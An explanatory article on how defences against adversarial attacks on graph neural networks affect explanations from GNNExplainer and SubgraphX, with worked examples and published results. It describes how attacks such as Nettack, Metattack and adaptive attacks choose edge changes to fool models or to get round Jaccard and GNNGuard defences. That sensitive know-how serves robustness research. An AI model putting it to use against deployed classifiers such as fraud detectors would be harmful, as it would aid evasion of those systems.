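# Do defences against adversarial attacks make graph neural networks easier or harder to explain?

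## Background: graph neural networks, attacks on them, and explanations of their predictions

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). A molecule can be represented as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and so can a social network or a collection of papers that cite one another. Small, deliberate changes to the graph can make a GNN give wrong answers, and researchers have built defences against such changes. Other researchers have built tools that identify the edges and features behind a given prediction. In *Robustness questions the interpretability of graph neural networks*, Lukyanov, Sazonov and colleagues (2025) criticise most studies of trustworthy AI for treating robustness and interpretability as separate goals, and they set out to measure how defences affect explanations.

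### Message passing

A graph $G = (A, X)$ consists of an adjacency matrix $A$ and a feature matrix $X$. The entry in row $u$, column $v$ of $A$ is 1 when an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$, and 0 otherwise. Each row of $X$ holds one node's features. In a citation network, for example, a paper's row might record which words appear in its abstract. In node classification, the model gets one large graph with labels on a few nodes and predicts the labels of the rest, such as each paper's topic. In graph classification, it gets many graphs and predicts one label for each, such as whether a molecule causes mutations in bacteria.

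A GNN works in layers. Every node $v$ starts with its feature vector, $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$, and each layer replaces that vector with a new one. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, split a layer into three operations, which fit into one formula:

$$h_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\Big(h_v^{(l-1)},\; \mathrm{AGG}\big(\{\mathrm{MSG}(h_v^{(l-1)}, h_u^{(l-1)}) : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

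Here $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours. MSG computes a message for each edge from the vectors at its two ends (and the edge's type, if it has one). AGG combines the incoming messages into one vector. UPDATE combines that vector with $v$'s old vector, using learned weights and a non-linear function. After $L$ layers, a classifier turns $h_v^{(L)}$ into a probability for each class.

The aggregation does not depend on the order of the neighbours, and all nodes share the same functions. Bahi (2026) points out in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that this sharing lets one trained model run on graphs of any size. After $L$ rounds, a node's vector carries information from nodes up to $L$ edges away. Ying and colleagues call this neighbourhood the node's computation graph. Together with the model, it fully determines the prediction, so an explanation can ignore the rest of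 the graph.

Four architectures recur in the experiments on robustness and explanation, and they differ mainly in how they aggregate. The graph convolutional network (GCN) averages the neighbours' vectors, weighted by how many edges each node has. GraphSAGE (from "sample and aggregate") can work from a random sample of the neighbours and handles the node's own vector separately from theirs. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds the neighbours' vectors, so the result depends on the number of neighbours as well as their kind. The graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. All four date from 2016 to 2018. *Framework GNN-AID* (Lukyanov, Drobyshevskiy and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software toolkit for attacking, defending and explaining GNNs, calls them the most popular choices for graph problems.

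### Evasion and poisoning

Training a GNN $f$ means choosing weights $\theta$ that make a loss small on the labelled data. An attacker tries to make the model's loss large by changing the graph, and a perturbation budget limits the size of the change. Let $\Phi(G)$ be the set of graphs that the attacker can reach from $G$ within the budget. If the attacker may change only edges and the budget is $\Delta$, then $\Phi(G)$ contains every graph that differs from $G$ in at most $\Delta$ edges.

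An evasion attack happens at prediction time, when training is over and the weights stay fixed. Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023), in *Poisoning × Evasion*, write it as a maximisation:

$$\max_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}\big(f_{\theta}(\hat{G})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}$ is a loss that grows as the predictions get worse. Suppose a toy model flags an account as fraudulent when the average risk score of the account and its neighbours exceeds 0.5. A fraudster has a score of 0.9 and two neighbours with 0.8 and 0.7, so the average is 0.8 and the model flags the account. The fraudster now befriends three ordinary users who each have a score of 0.1. The average over six accounts drops to 0.45 and the flag disappears, although every risk score is the same as before.

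A poisoning attack happens before training, so the weights themselves depend on what the attacker did:

$$\max_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(\hat{G})\big)$$

This is a two-level problem. The inner level is ordinary training on the altered graph, and the outer level is a search for the graph that makes the trained model perform worst. The problem is much harder to solve because the attacker would have to retrain the model to measure the exact effect of any one change.

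In the toy case, suppose training puts the threshold halfway between the average of the labelled fraudsters (0.8) and the average of the labelled honest users (0.2), which gives 0.5. Before training, the attacker links the labelled honest users to risky accounts until their average reaches 0.7. Training then puts the threshold at 0.75. Any fraudster with an average of 0.7 now passes as honest, even if nobody has changed that fraudster's neighbourhood.

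### Why edges are a target, and two early attacks

To make an image classifier misclassify a picture at prediction time, an attacker has to change that picture, because the classifier processes each one separately. A GNN combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. This usually helps, since linked nodes tend to belong to the same class, but it also means that an attacker can leave a node's features alone and change its links or another node nearby. Edges are also easy to fake in many GNN applications, since anyone can add a friend or post a review. Attacking edges is harder in one respect, because an edge is either present or absent, so the tiny continuous adjustments that work on pixels have no direct counterpart.

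*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) presented the first attacks of this kind, with an algorithm named Nettack that targets a single node. Nettack works on a surrogate for the real model, a GCN without the non-linear step, for which it can quickly compute the effect of any change. It scores every permitted edge change and feature change by how far it raises the target's most likely wrong class above the right one, makes the highest-scoring change, and repeats until the budget of changes runs out. To keep the changes hard to notice, the distribution of node degrees (how many edges each node has) must also stay almost the same, and a node may only gain features that plausibly go with the ones it already has.

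On Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers, the attack reduced the share of target nodes that the GCN classified correctly from 0.90 to 0.01. The attacker could make as many changes as the target's degree plus two, and the GCN was retrained on the altered graph. Changes to edges did more damage than changes to features, and both together did the most. The attack needed direct access to the target to succeed this often. When the attacker could manipulate only five of the target's neighbours, the GCN still classified 0.67 of the targets correctly. Adding random links from the target to nodes of other classes did slightly more harm, leaving 0.61 correct.

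Nettack targets one node at a time. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced an attack, now known as Metattack, that aims to reduce the accuracy of the whole model and addresses the two-level problem directly. It treats the graph as a setting of the training procedure, like the learning rate. The algorithm trains a surrogate model for 100 steps, then differentiates back through all of them to estimate how each possible edge change would affect the loss after training. It adds or deletes the edge with the best score and repeats the process. The attacker doesn't have the test nodes' labels, so the strongest version uses the surrogate's predictions instead.

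Changing 5% of the edges, about 400 of 7,981, raised the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5%. These rates cover all the unlabelled nodes, whereas Nettack's more dramatic figures cover a chosen few. On Citeseer, another citation network, the same budget made the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignores the edges altogether. In an analysis on Cora-ML, about 71% of the changes were new edges between nodes of different classes. This does not fully explain the damage, because a baseline that uses every true label to randomly add edges between classes and delete them within classes only raised the error to 18.0%. Zügner and Günnemann leave open what makes their attack's edges so harmful.

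They also found that, as in the toy threshold example, the harm is in what the model learned. They trained one set of weights on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a version with 25% of its edges changed, then tested each set on both graphs. The clean weights scored 0.85 on the clean graph and 0.83 on the poisoned one. The poisoned weights scored only about half, even on the clean graph.

Attackers can also add fake nodes instead of rewiring existing ones. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review of the field, describes a method that gives the fake nodes edges and labels one after another, so that the final graph remains statistically similar to the original.

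### Attacks that do both

Evasion and poisoning are harder to separate on graphs than elsewhere. Most of these experiments use transductive learning, which means that the test nodes are already part of the graph during training, with their features and edges but without their labels. Anyone who tampers with a test node therefore also tampers with the training data. Zügner and colleagues conclude that evasion with fixed weights is not a realistic model of this setting, and that attackers and defenders should expect the model to be retrained.

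Erdogan and colleagues studied attackers with access at both stages. They gave the attacker a budget of 5% of the edges, split equally between poisoning and evasion. In the simpler version, the attacker poisons first and evades afterwards. In the joint version, each poisoning step includes a simulated evasion attack, so the attacker looks for a training graph that will leave the model easy to fool later. The table gives some of their accuracies in the transductive setting and, for the combined attack, shows whichever version did better.

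| Model and dataset | Clean | Evasion only | Poisoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, PubMed | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| GCN, Cora | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| GAT, Cora | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

PubMed has 19,717 nodes, and the model trained on labels for 60 of them. Erdogan and colleagues think poisoning works so well there because labels are so scarce that a few edges can cut off the flow of information from the labelled nodes to the rest of the graph. The GAT on Cora is a counterexample, since spending the whole budget on evasion hurt it more than the combination did. When the test nodes joined the Cora graph only after training, poisoning alone took the GCN from 0.75 to 0.68, a much smaller fall than the one in the table.

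### Explanations as masks

A post-hoc explainer takes a trained model and one of its predictions, and reports which parts of the input the prediction depended on. It leaves the model as it is. (Self-interpretable models, by contrast, produce an explanation as part of their output, which restricts how one can build them.) For a GNN the report usually takes the form of a mask, a score between 0 and 1 for each edge or feature. Lukyanov, Sazonov and colleagues define a feature mask $M_X$ and an edge mask $M_A$, and obtain the important part of the graph by multiplying entry by entry:

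$$X^{\mathrm{int}} = X \odot M_X, \qquad A^{\mathrm{int}} = A \odot M_A$$

A score of 1 keeps an edge at full strength, 0.5 halves it, and 0 removes it. In the fraud example, a good explainer would account for the vanished flag by giving high scores to the three new friendships, since they pulled the average below the threshold. Those links are poor evidence of honesty, but the mask would still be correct, because it describes what the model used, whether or not the model should have used it.

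### GNNExplainer

Ying and colleagues describe GNNExplainer as the first general method for explaining GNNs. Lukyanov, Sazonov and colleagues made it their main explainer because it is fairly fast and works with any architecture. It explains one prediction at a time, for a node $v$, and begins by cutting the graph down to $v$'s computation graph $G_c$. Within that it looks for a small subgraph $G_S$, with features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the model's prediction $Y$:

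$$\max_{G_S} \; MI\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H\big(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S\big)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and largest when all classes are equally likely. $H(Y)$ is constant because the model does not change, so the goal is to make the second term small by finding a subgraph on which the model is as certain as possible.

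The entropy in this objective is just as low when the model becomes certain of a class other than the one it predicted. People usually want to know why the model predicted a particular class $c$. To answer that, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with the negative log-probability of $c$, which is small only when the model is confident in $c$.

The next problem is the number of candidates. A computation graph with 30 edges has more than a billion possible sets of edges, so the method gives up on yes-or-no choices. It assigns each edge a trainable number, collects these in a matrix $M$, and passes them through the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Written for a single class $c$, the problem becomes:

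$$\min_{M} \; -\log P\big(Y = c \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M),\; X = X_c\big)$$

Here $A_c$ and $X_c$ are the adjacency matrix and features of the computation graph. Gradient descent can solve this, just as it trains a network. The program runs the GNN on the graph with its weakened edges, measures the loss, adjusts $M$, and repeats 100 to 300 times, keeping the GNN's weights fixed.

In this step, each mask entry can be read as the probability that an edge is present, independently of the others. The method should then average the model's uncertainty over many random graphs, but it instead evaluates the model once, on the average graph. The uncertainty on the average graph bounds the average uncertainty only under a convexity assumption that neural networks do not satisfy. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this but say that, in their experience, the search often settles on good explanations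 when given suitable penalties. The search is still not guaranteed to find the best subgraph, and two runs from different starting values can produce different masks.

The penalties are necessary because the loss above has a useless solution. A mask of all ones keeps the whole computation graph and reproduces the original prediction exactly. Ying and colleagues add the sum of the mask entries to the loss, with a weight of 0.005. Leaving the other terms aside, it then pays to delete an edge whenever doing so lowers the predicted probability by less than about half a percent of its value. They also add an entropy penalty on each mask entry $m$,

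$$-m \log m - (1-m)\log(1-m)$$

which is zero at 0 and at 1 and highest at 0.5. (This entropy concerns the mask, whereas the one in the objective concerned the model's output.) It pushes each edge towards a clear in or out, since an edge at half strength corresponds to nothing in the original graph.

GNNExplainer uses a separate mask for features. It replaces unwanted features with values drawn at random from the data instead of zeros, because a zero can itself be informative, for instance when it means that a word is missing from an abstract. Finally, it removes edges whose scores fall below a threshold and keeps the connected component that contains $v$. The threshold is needed because a sigmoid never outputs exactly zero.

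Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on graphs in which they had planted the patterns that determined the labels. In one dataset, they attached 80 five-node, house-shaped patterns to a random graph of 300 nodes and labelled the nodes by their position in a house. The right explanation for such a label should be the house. Over four datasets of this type, GNNExplainer beat explanations from gradients and from attention weights by 17.1% on average, and by up to 43.0% on the hardest. The test assumes that the GNN relied on the planted pattern. If the GNN used something else to predict the label correctly, the test would count a truthful explanation as wrong.

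### SubgraphX

GNNExplainer scores edges one by one, and the edges it picks for a whole-graph prediction need not be connected to each other. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* that people find connected subgraphs easier to understand, and that a subgraph's importance is not just the sum of the importance of its edges. Their method, SubgraphX, considers only connected subgraphs up to a chosen size and scores each one as a whole.

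The score is a Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among players. The candidate subgraph $G_i$ counts as one player and every node outside it as another, which gives a set of players $P$. The gain is the probability $f$ that the model gives to the predicted class when only some of the players are present:

$$\phi(G_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\Big(f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S)\Big)$$

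Each term measures how much the subgraph adds to a coalition $S$ of other nodes, and the fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before the subgraph. Suppose there is one outside node, and the probability is 0.1 with neither present, 0.5 with the subgraph alone, 0.2 with the node alone and 0.9 with both. The subgraph adds 0.4 on its own and 0.7 when the node is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. A score based on the subgraph alone would miss the effect of its interaction with the node.

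SubgraphX looks for good candidates with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. Each path through the tree starts at the full graph and deletes one node at a time, along with its edges, until the remaining subgraph is small enough. SubgraphX runs 20 such paths, at first favouring deletions it has rarely tried and later those that have led to high scores. It then returns the best of the subgraphs at the ends of the paths.

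SubgraphX is slow because each score needs many runs of the GNN. The number of coalitions doubles with each extra player, and an exact calculation took more than 10 hours per graph on molecules with about 25 atoms. Yuan and colleagues reduced the computation by counting only players within reach of the GNN's layers and by sampling 100 coalitions. (For players outside a coalition, they set the features to zero but leave the edges in place, because GNNs are very sensitive to structural changes.) Each score still takes 200 runs of the model, and one new step down the tree can take 2,400 because there are up to 12 candidate deletions to score. GNNExplainer needs a few hundred runs for a whole explanation. On the same molecules, SubgraphX averaged 77.8 seconds per graph and GNNExplainer 16.2.

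SubgraphX takes longer than GNNExplainer, but it better identified the parts of a molecule that mattered to the prediction. When Yuan and colleagues deleted the part each explainer had marked as important, the model's prediction dropped by 0.55 for SubgraphX and 0.19 for GNNExplainer. However, SubgraphX becomes much slower on larger graphs. Lukyanov, Sazonov and colleagues report that it can take one to three days for a single node in the Amazon Photo and Computers datasets, so they used it only as a supplementary method. Their benchmark of defended models therefore relies mainly on GNNExplainer, which is faster but may not find the best explanation.

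### What a defence does to an explanation

For their benchmark, Lukyanov and colleagues define a defence as a method that may alter the graph, turning $G$ into a cleaned version $G^{\mathrm{def}}$, or the model, turning $f$ into $f^{\mathrm{def}}$. Their defences against poisoning act before training, and those against evasion act during it. A mask depends on both the graph and the model, so a defence that alters either one can change the mask.

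In the example of the fraudster with three new friends, one defence might delete the suspicious links, so that no explainer could highlight them and the mask would cover only the two old neighbours. Another might train the model to rely more on an account's own risk score. The links would remain but matter less, so an accurate mask would score them lower. Either way, the mask would differ from the one for the undefended model, but that difference wouldn't mean that the explainer had got better or worse. Because a defence changes what there is to explain, the question is whether the basis for the new model's predictions on the new graph is easier or harder for an explainer to find.

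## Seven defences and what each one changes

The benchmark compares undefended models with models that have one of seven defences. Two of these, Jaccard edge removal and GNNGuard, aim to stop poisoning and come from research on graphs. The other five are adversarial training, gradient regularisation, defensive distillation, feature quantisation and an autoencoder. They aim to stop evasion and come mostly from research on images. Images have no graph edges, so these defences protect a node's features without checking its links.

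In the paper on their GNN-AID toolkit, Lukyanov and colleagues list the order in which attacks and defences act. A poisoning defence works on training data that an attacker may already have altered. An evasion defence then acts on each batch, changing either the data before the training step or the loss or gradients after it. Defences that alter the architecture do so once, before training starts. The sequence has no step that cleans the input again at prediction time, which matters for quantisation and the autoencoder.

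The table shows what each defence alters and the settings that Lukyanov and colleagues chose for the benchmark.

| Defence | Aimed at | What it alters | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard edge removal | Poisoning | The graph's edges | Similarity threshold 0.4 |
| GNNGuard | Poisoning | The weight of each edge inside the model | 50 training iterations, learning rate 0.01 |
| Adversarial training | Evasion | The learned function | Feature changes of 0.01 |
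| Gradient regularisation | Evasion | The learned function | Strength 50 |
| Defensive distillation | Evasion | The learned function | Temperature 5 |
| Quantisation | Evasion | The features | 8 levels |
| Autoencoder | Evasion | The features | Layers of 7 and 5 units, loss weight 0.1 |

### Jaccard edge removal

Poisoning attacks often add edges between nodes that have little in common, as Metattack did on Cora-ML. Jaccard edge removal therefore deletes edges between dissimilar nodes before training. It measures similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of features that both nodes have divided by the number that at least one of them has:

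$$J_{uv} = \frac{|\{k : x_{uk} = 1 \text{ and } x_{vk} = 1\}|}{|\{k : x_{uk} = 1 \text{ or } x_{vk} = 1\}|}$$

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the defence that drops an edge when $J_{uv}$ is at or below the threshold.

Suppose a vocabulary has six words, and two linked papers have the feature vectors $(1,1,0,1,0,0)$ and $(1,0,0,1,1,0)$. They share the first and fourth words and contain four different words between them. The index is 2/4 = 0.5, so the defence keeps the edge at a threshold of 0.4. If the second paper also contained the sixth word, the index would be 2/5 = 0.4 and the defence would delete the edge, even though the papers would still share the same two words.

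A threshold of 0.4 is very strict for real papers. If two papers have $k$ words each and share $s$ of them, the index is $s/(2k-s)$, which exceeds 0.4 only when $s$ is more than four sevenths of $k$. A typical paper in Cora has about 18 of the 1,433 vocabulary words, so two such papers would need at least 11 words in common. Papers on the same topic will seldom overlap that much. Lukyanov and colleagues do not report how many edges survived, but the filter probably deleted most of Cora's edges, including genuine citations.

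Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried much lower thresholds of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*. If two papers have 18 words each, keeping the edge between them requires at least two shared words at 0.03 and four at 0.1. These settings would delete edges between papers with almost nothing in common and keep most others.

The defence takes edges away from the explainer and also changes the model, which learns from a different graph. If the filter deleted every edge, the GNN would become an ordinary classifier of each node's own features. The deleted fake edges could not mislead it, and an explainer would have no edges to score. Its explanations would be short because there were no edges to include, so their length would be little evidence of how well the explainer had worked.

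### GNNGuard

GNNGuard also distrusts edges between dissimilar nodes, but it works inside the model and usually reduces an edge's influence instead of deleting it. Before each layer, it compares the current vectors of every two linked nodes by their cosine similarity $C_{uv}$, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. As Mujkanovic and colleagues describe the original code, GNNGuard then computes

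$$S_{uv} = A_{uv} \cdot C_{uv} \cdot \mathbb{1}[C_{uv} \geq 0.1]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the similarity is at least 0.1 and 0 otherwise. It divides each node's scores by their sum, adds a link from the node to itself with weight $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the number of neighbours that remain, and applies the exponential function to all the weights that are not zero.

If a node has three neighbours whose similarities to it are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.05, the filter drops the third. The other two get scores of 0.67 and 0.33, and the node's link to itself gets 0.33. Taking the exponential turns these scores into weights of about 1.95, 1.40 and 1.40. The more similar neighbour therefore counts about 1.4 times as much as the less similar one, even though its similarity is twice as high. GNNGuard then blends these weights with those from the previous layer.

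The benchmark paper describes the weights as learned together with the rest of the network. But in the code that Mujkanovic and colleagues followed, a fixed rule sets the weights, and the network learns only how much to blend in the previous layer's weights. They also note that training does not send gradients back through the similarity calculation.

This last detail could affect explanations, because when an explainer hides some of a node's features, it changes the node's similarity to its neighbours and therefore the weights of its edges. A feature can thus matter both through its own value and through its effect on edge weights. GNNExplainer adjusts its mask by following gradients, so if the similarity calculation blocks them, it will detect only the first effect.

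The benchmark classifies GNNGuard as a defence against poisoning, but it stays in the model at prediction time, so it can also reduce the influence of edges that an attacker adds after training. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested it against both kinds of attack.

### Adversarial training and gradient regularisation

Adversarial training attacks the model while it learns and trains it to answer correctly anyway. The benchmark uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every feature by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss:

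$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \,\ell(f(x), y)\big)$$

The training loss then includes a term for the original input and a term for the altered one, with a weight $\lambda$ on the second:

$$L = \ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\, \ell(f(x'), y)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the altered inputs are unlike real Cora papers, whose word features are all 0 or 1. Although each change is small, FGSM changes all 1,433 entries at once, so it can shift a weighted sum of the features by as much as changing about 14 whole words of average weight, when a typical paper has only 18. The edges stay the same, so this training doesn't expose the model to fake citations.

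Adversarial training against changes to the edges would need a different inner problem, a search over the altered graphs within the attacker's budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues consider this an unsolved question because the robustness gains so far have come from additional techniques such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They also warn that the method assumes a clean graph. On a poisoned graph, it trains the model to give the same answers on graphs close to the poisoned one, which could reinforce the attack.

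Gradient regularisation instead penalises the model when its output changes quickly. It takes a step of length $h$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, to a point $z$, and adds a penalty for how much the output changes on the way:

$$L = \ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{h^2 n}\,\lVert f(z) - f(x)\rVert_2^2, \qquad z = x + h\,\frac{\nabla_x \ell(f(x), y)}{\lVert \nabla_x \ell(f(x), y)\rVert_2}$$

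The change in output divided by $h$ estimates the slope, so the penalty is roughly the slope squared. Suppose $n = 1$ and the output changes by 0.02 over a step of 0.1. The slope is 0.2 and its square is 0.04, which gives a penalty of 2 when multiplied by the benchmark's strength of 50. The ordinary loss for a correct prediction with 90% confidence is only about 0.1, so the penalty strongly pushes training towards a flatter function.

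Both methods change the function that the model learns, but not the graph or the features. Small changes in the input should therefore affect the output less, which might also make explanations more stable. However, a less sensitive function is not always easier to explain. If a model gave every node the same output, every mask would reproduce that output perfectly, even though no edge or feature affected it.

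### Defensive distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher gives each class $i$ a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities at a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. With two classes and scores of 5 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.993 at $T=1$ and 0.73 at the benchmark's temperature of 5. The student learns from these softer probabilities instead of labels that mark each class as right or wrong.

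In the original method for images, both models train at the high temperature, and the student then predicts at $T=1$. A model with two classes needs a gap of 23 between its scores to reach a probability of 0.99 at temperature 5. At temperature 1, the same gap gives a probability within about one ten-billionth of 1. The probability then hardly responds to small changes in the input, so its gradients give an attacker very little information. The model can still be easy to fool, because a different attack may find the changes that alter its prediction.

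GNNExplainer relies on gradients too. If a model remains almost certain of its answer when most of the graph is missing, deleting edges barely increases the explainer's prediction loss, so the penalty on mask size will push it towards a small mask. A short explanation may then reflect the model's extreme confidence more than the importance of the few remaining edges. However, the effect depends on the implementation. A student that learns softened probabilities and predicts at $T=1$ throughout would become less confident than its teacher, and the benchmark paper does not specify the student's temperature.

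### Quantisation and the autoencoder

Quantisation rounds each feature to the nearest of a fixed set of evenly spaced values. With eight levels between 0 and 1, a simple version is

$$q(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}(7x)}{7}$$

which turns 0.30 into 2/7, or about 0.29. It can erase a small adversarial change, because 0.01 rounds back to 0. But Cora's features are all 0 or 1 to begin with, and both values are already on the grid, so this rounding does nothing to them. A grid with slightly different levels could replace 0 and 1 by two other numbers, but it would still keep them apart and lose no information.

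For Cora, then, training on quantised features should be almost the same as ordinary training. Rounding the input at prediction time could still help by cleaning it, but GNN-AID's sequence doesn't include that step. Any large difference between the explanations of the quantised and undefended models on Cora would therefore need another cause.

Quantisation can matter when the features are not binary. PubMed's features measure how characteristic a word is of a paper, so rounding changes them. Rounding can also affect Cora, depending on how the data is prepared. Some programs divide each row by its sum, which gives every word in an 18-word paper a value of about 0.056. On the eight-level grid, these values all round to 0, so the paper loses all its word features.

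An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. The defence adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the features and trains the autoencoder to recover the original:

$$L = \lVert \mathrm{AE}(x + \epsilon) - x \rVert_1$$

The compressed version is meant to keep the main patterns in the data and drop an attacker's small changes. In the benchmark, the narrowest layer has to summarise up to 3,703 features in only five numbers. The loss also has a poor solution that is easy to reach, which is to output zeros every time. On Cora, this gets about 1,415 of a paper's 1,433 entries right, because most words are absent from any one paper.

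If the GNN learns from the rebuilt features, an explainer has to score those instead of the actual words. The rebuilt value for one word depends on all the other words in the paper, because all the values are rebuilt from the same five numbers. A high score for "neural", for example, might reflect related words, and the paper might not contain "neural" at all.

### Accuracy with and without the defences

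The benchmark's tables compare explanation scores and give no accuracies under attack, so a model that counts as defended there is not necessarily robust. In the GNN-AID paper, Lukyanov and colleagues measured accuracy on Cora for three of the defences under two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an evasion attack that repeats FGSM in small steps and keeps the total change within the budget. The contrastive loss gradient attack (CLGA) is a poisoning attack that needs no labels. It makes two altered copies of the graph, scores how well a model can match each node to itself across the copies, and makes the edge flips that would reduce this score the most.

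The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 15 runs. The researchers left out cases where the only defence was for a different type of attack than the one they ran, except for Jaccard under PGD.

| Attack | Jaccard | No evasion defence | Adversarial training | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 90 ± 0 | 88 ± 2 | 91 ± 1 |
| None | Yes | 82 ± 5 | 81 ± 5 | 80 ± 5 |
| PGD | No | 57 ± 3 | 78 ± 3 | 70 ± 4 |
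| PGD | Yes | 46 ± 4 | 69 ± 5 | 63 ± 2 |
| CLGA | No | 67 ± 2 | – | – |
| CLGA | Yes | 76 ± 6 | 67 ± 3 | 61 ± 2 |

Each defence helped against the attack it was meant for. Adversarial training recovered 21 of the 33 points of accuracy that the undefended model lost under PGD, and gradient regularisation recovered 13. Neither had much effect on clean accuracy. Jaccard raised accuracy under CLGA from 67% to 76% but reduced clean accuracy from 90% to 82%, as one would expect if it deleted many useful edges.

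Lukyanov and colleagues conclude that the defences conflict, because adding a second one made the model less accurate in every case. The evidence for this is clearer for poisoning than for evasion. Adding Jaccard to adversarial training lowered accuracy by 9 points under PGD and by 7 points without any attack. Adding it to gradient regularisation lowered accuracy by 7 points under PGD and by 11 without any attack. Most of the loss under PGD therefore seems to be the loss that Jaccard causes even without an attack, and the evasion defences still worked about as well as they did without Jaccard.

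Under CLGA, the two types of defence do interfere. Adding adversarial training to Jaccard lowered accuracy by only 1 point on clean data but by 9 points on poisoned data, which cancelled Jaccard's entire benefit. Adding gradient regularisation lowered accuracy to 61, below the 67 of a model with no defence. The warning from Mujkanovic and colleagues may explain the result for adversarial training. If Jaccard misses some of the fake edges, the training may reinforce what the model learned from them.

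When both attacks were used together, the two combinations of defences scored 57 ± 4 and 42 ± 1. The higher score is presumably for Jaccard with adversarial training, which did better than the other pair under each attack separately. Lukyanov and colleagues say neither pair was effective against the combined attacks. But they don't give the accuracy of an undefended model under both attacks, so it isn't clear whether the defences helped a little, did nothing or made things worse.

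### Attacks that take the defence into account

CLGA chooses its edges without taking Jaccard's filtering into account. A defence that does well in such a test may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed for that particular defence. Research on images had this problem several years before research on graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner easily got around ten methods for detecting adversarial images, and that Athalye and colleagues then broke seven of the nine defences they studied. Those seven had made the model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the model's mistakes.

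Three of the benchmark's defences have image versions that failed in this way. Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation in 2017 with an attack that worked on the model's raw scores, where the gradients had not vanished. In the same year they defeated MagNet, the autoencoder defence that GNN-AID adapts. Athalye and colleagues got around image quantisation, which reduces the number of colour levels, by computing gradients as if the rounding step did nothing. These results are a good reason not to assume that the graph versions work, though they do not prove that those versions fail.

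Mujkanovic and colleagues ran a similar test for graphs. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven, usually the most cited in each category, before running any experiments. Two of them, Jaccard and GNNGuard, are also in the benchmark. For each defence they built attacks that used full knowledge of the model, its weights and the data but could change only edges. They tested both poisoning and evasion on Cora ML and Citeseer. They also tuned the defences to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy, so the comparison did not depend on poor settings.

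To compare models over a range of budgets, they used an area under a curve. Let $c(b)$ be the model's accuracy under the strongest attack with budget $b$, and let $a_{\mathrm{MLP}}$ be the accuracy of a simple network that ignores the edges. For attacks on the whole test set, the score is

$$\mathrm{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\mathrm{MLP}}\big)\, db$$

where $b_0$ is the budget at which the model becomes no better than the simple network. Beyond that point, the best defence is to throw the graph away. The measure suits the case of an overly strict Jaccard filter, because a model that resisted attacks only by ignoring its edges would score zero.

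Adaptive attacks reduced the robustness scores by 40% on average, compared with attacks built for an ordinary GCN and reused on the defended models. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN whose settings had also been tuned, and most of the others were about equal to it. SVD-GCN, which replaces the graph with a simplified version that keeps only its main patterns, did worst. Its accuracy on Cora ML fell below 24% when the attacker changed 2% of the edges, because the attack added edges that matched those patterns and so survived the simplification.

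Jaccard took about half an hour to break. An attacker who knows the threshold can add edges between nodes that are similar enough to pass it. GNNGuard took more technical work. Its filter blocked the gradients that the attack relied on, so Mujkanovic and colleagues had to rearrange the calculation to let the gradients through. The strongest attacks on GNNGuard deleted an unusually large share of edges, which makes sense because a filter that discounts fake edges has no way to restore real ones that were deleted.

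These tests assume a very well-informed attacker, and Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that real attackers will rarely know so much. A defence that fails these tests might still stop an ordinary attack. But an attack only sets an upper limit on a model's robustness, and a better attack might lower that limit.

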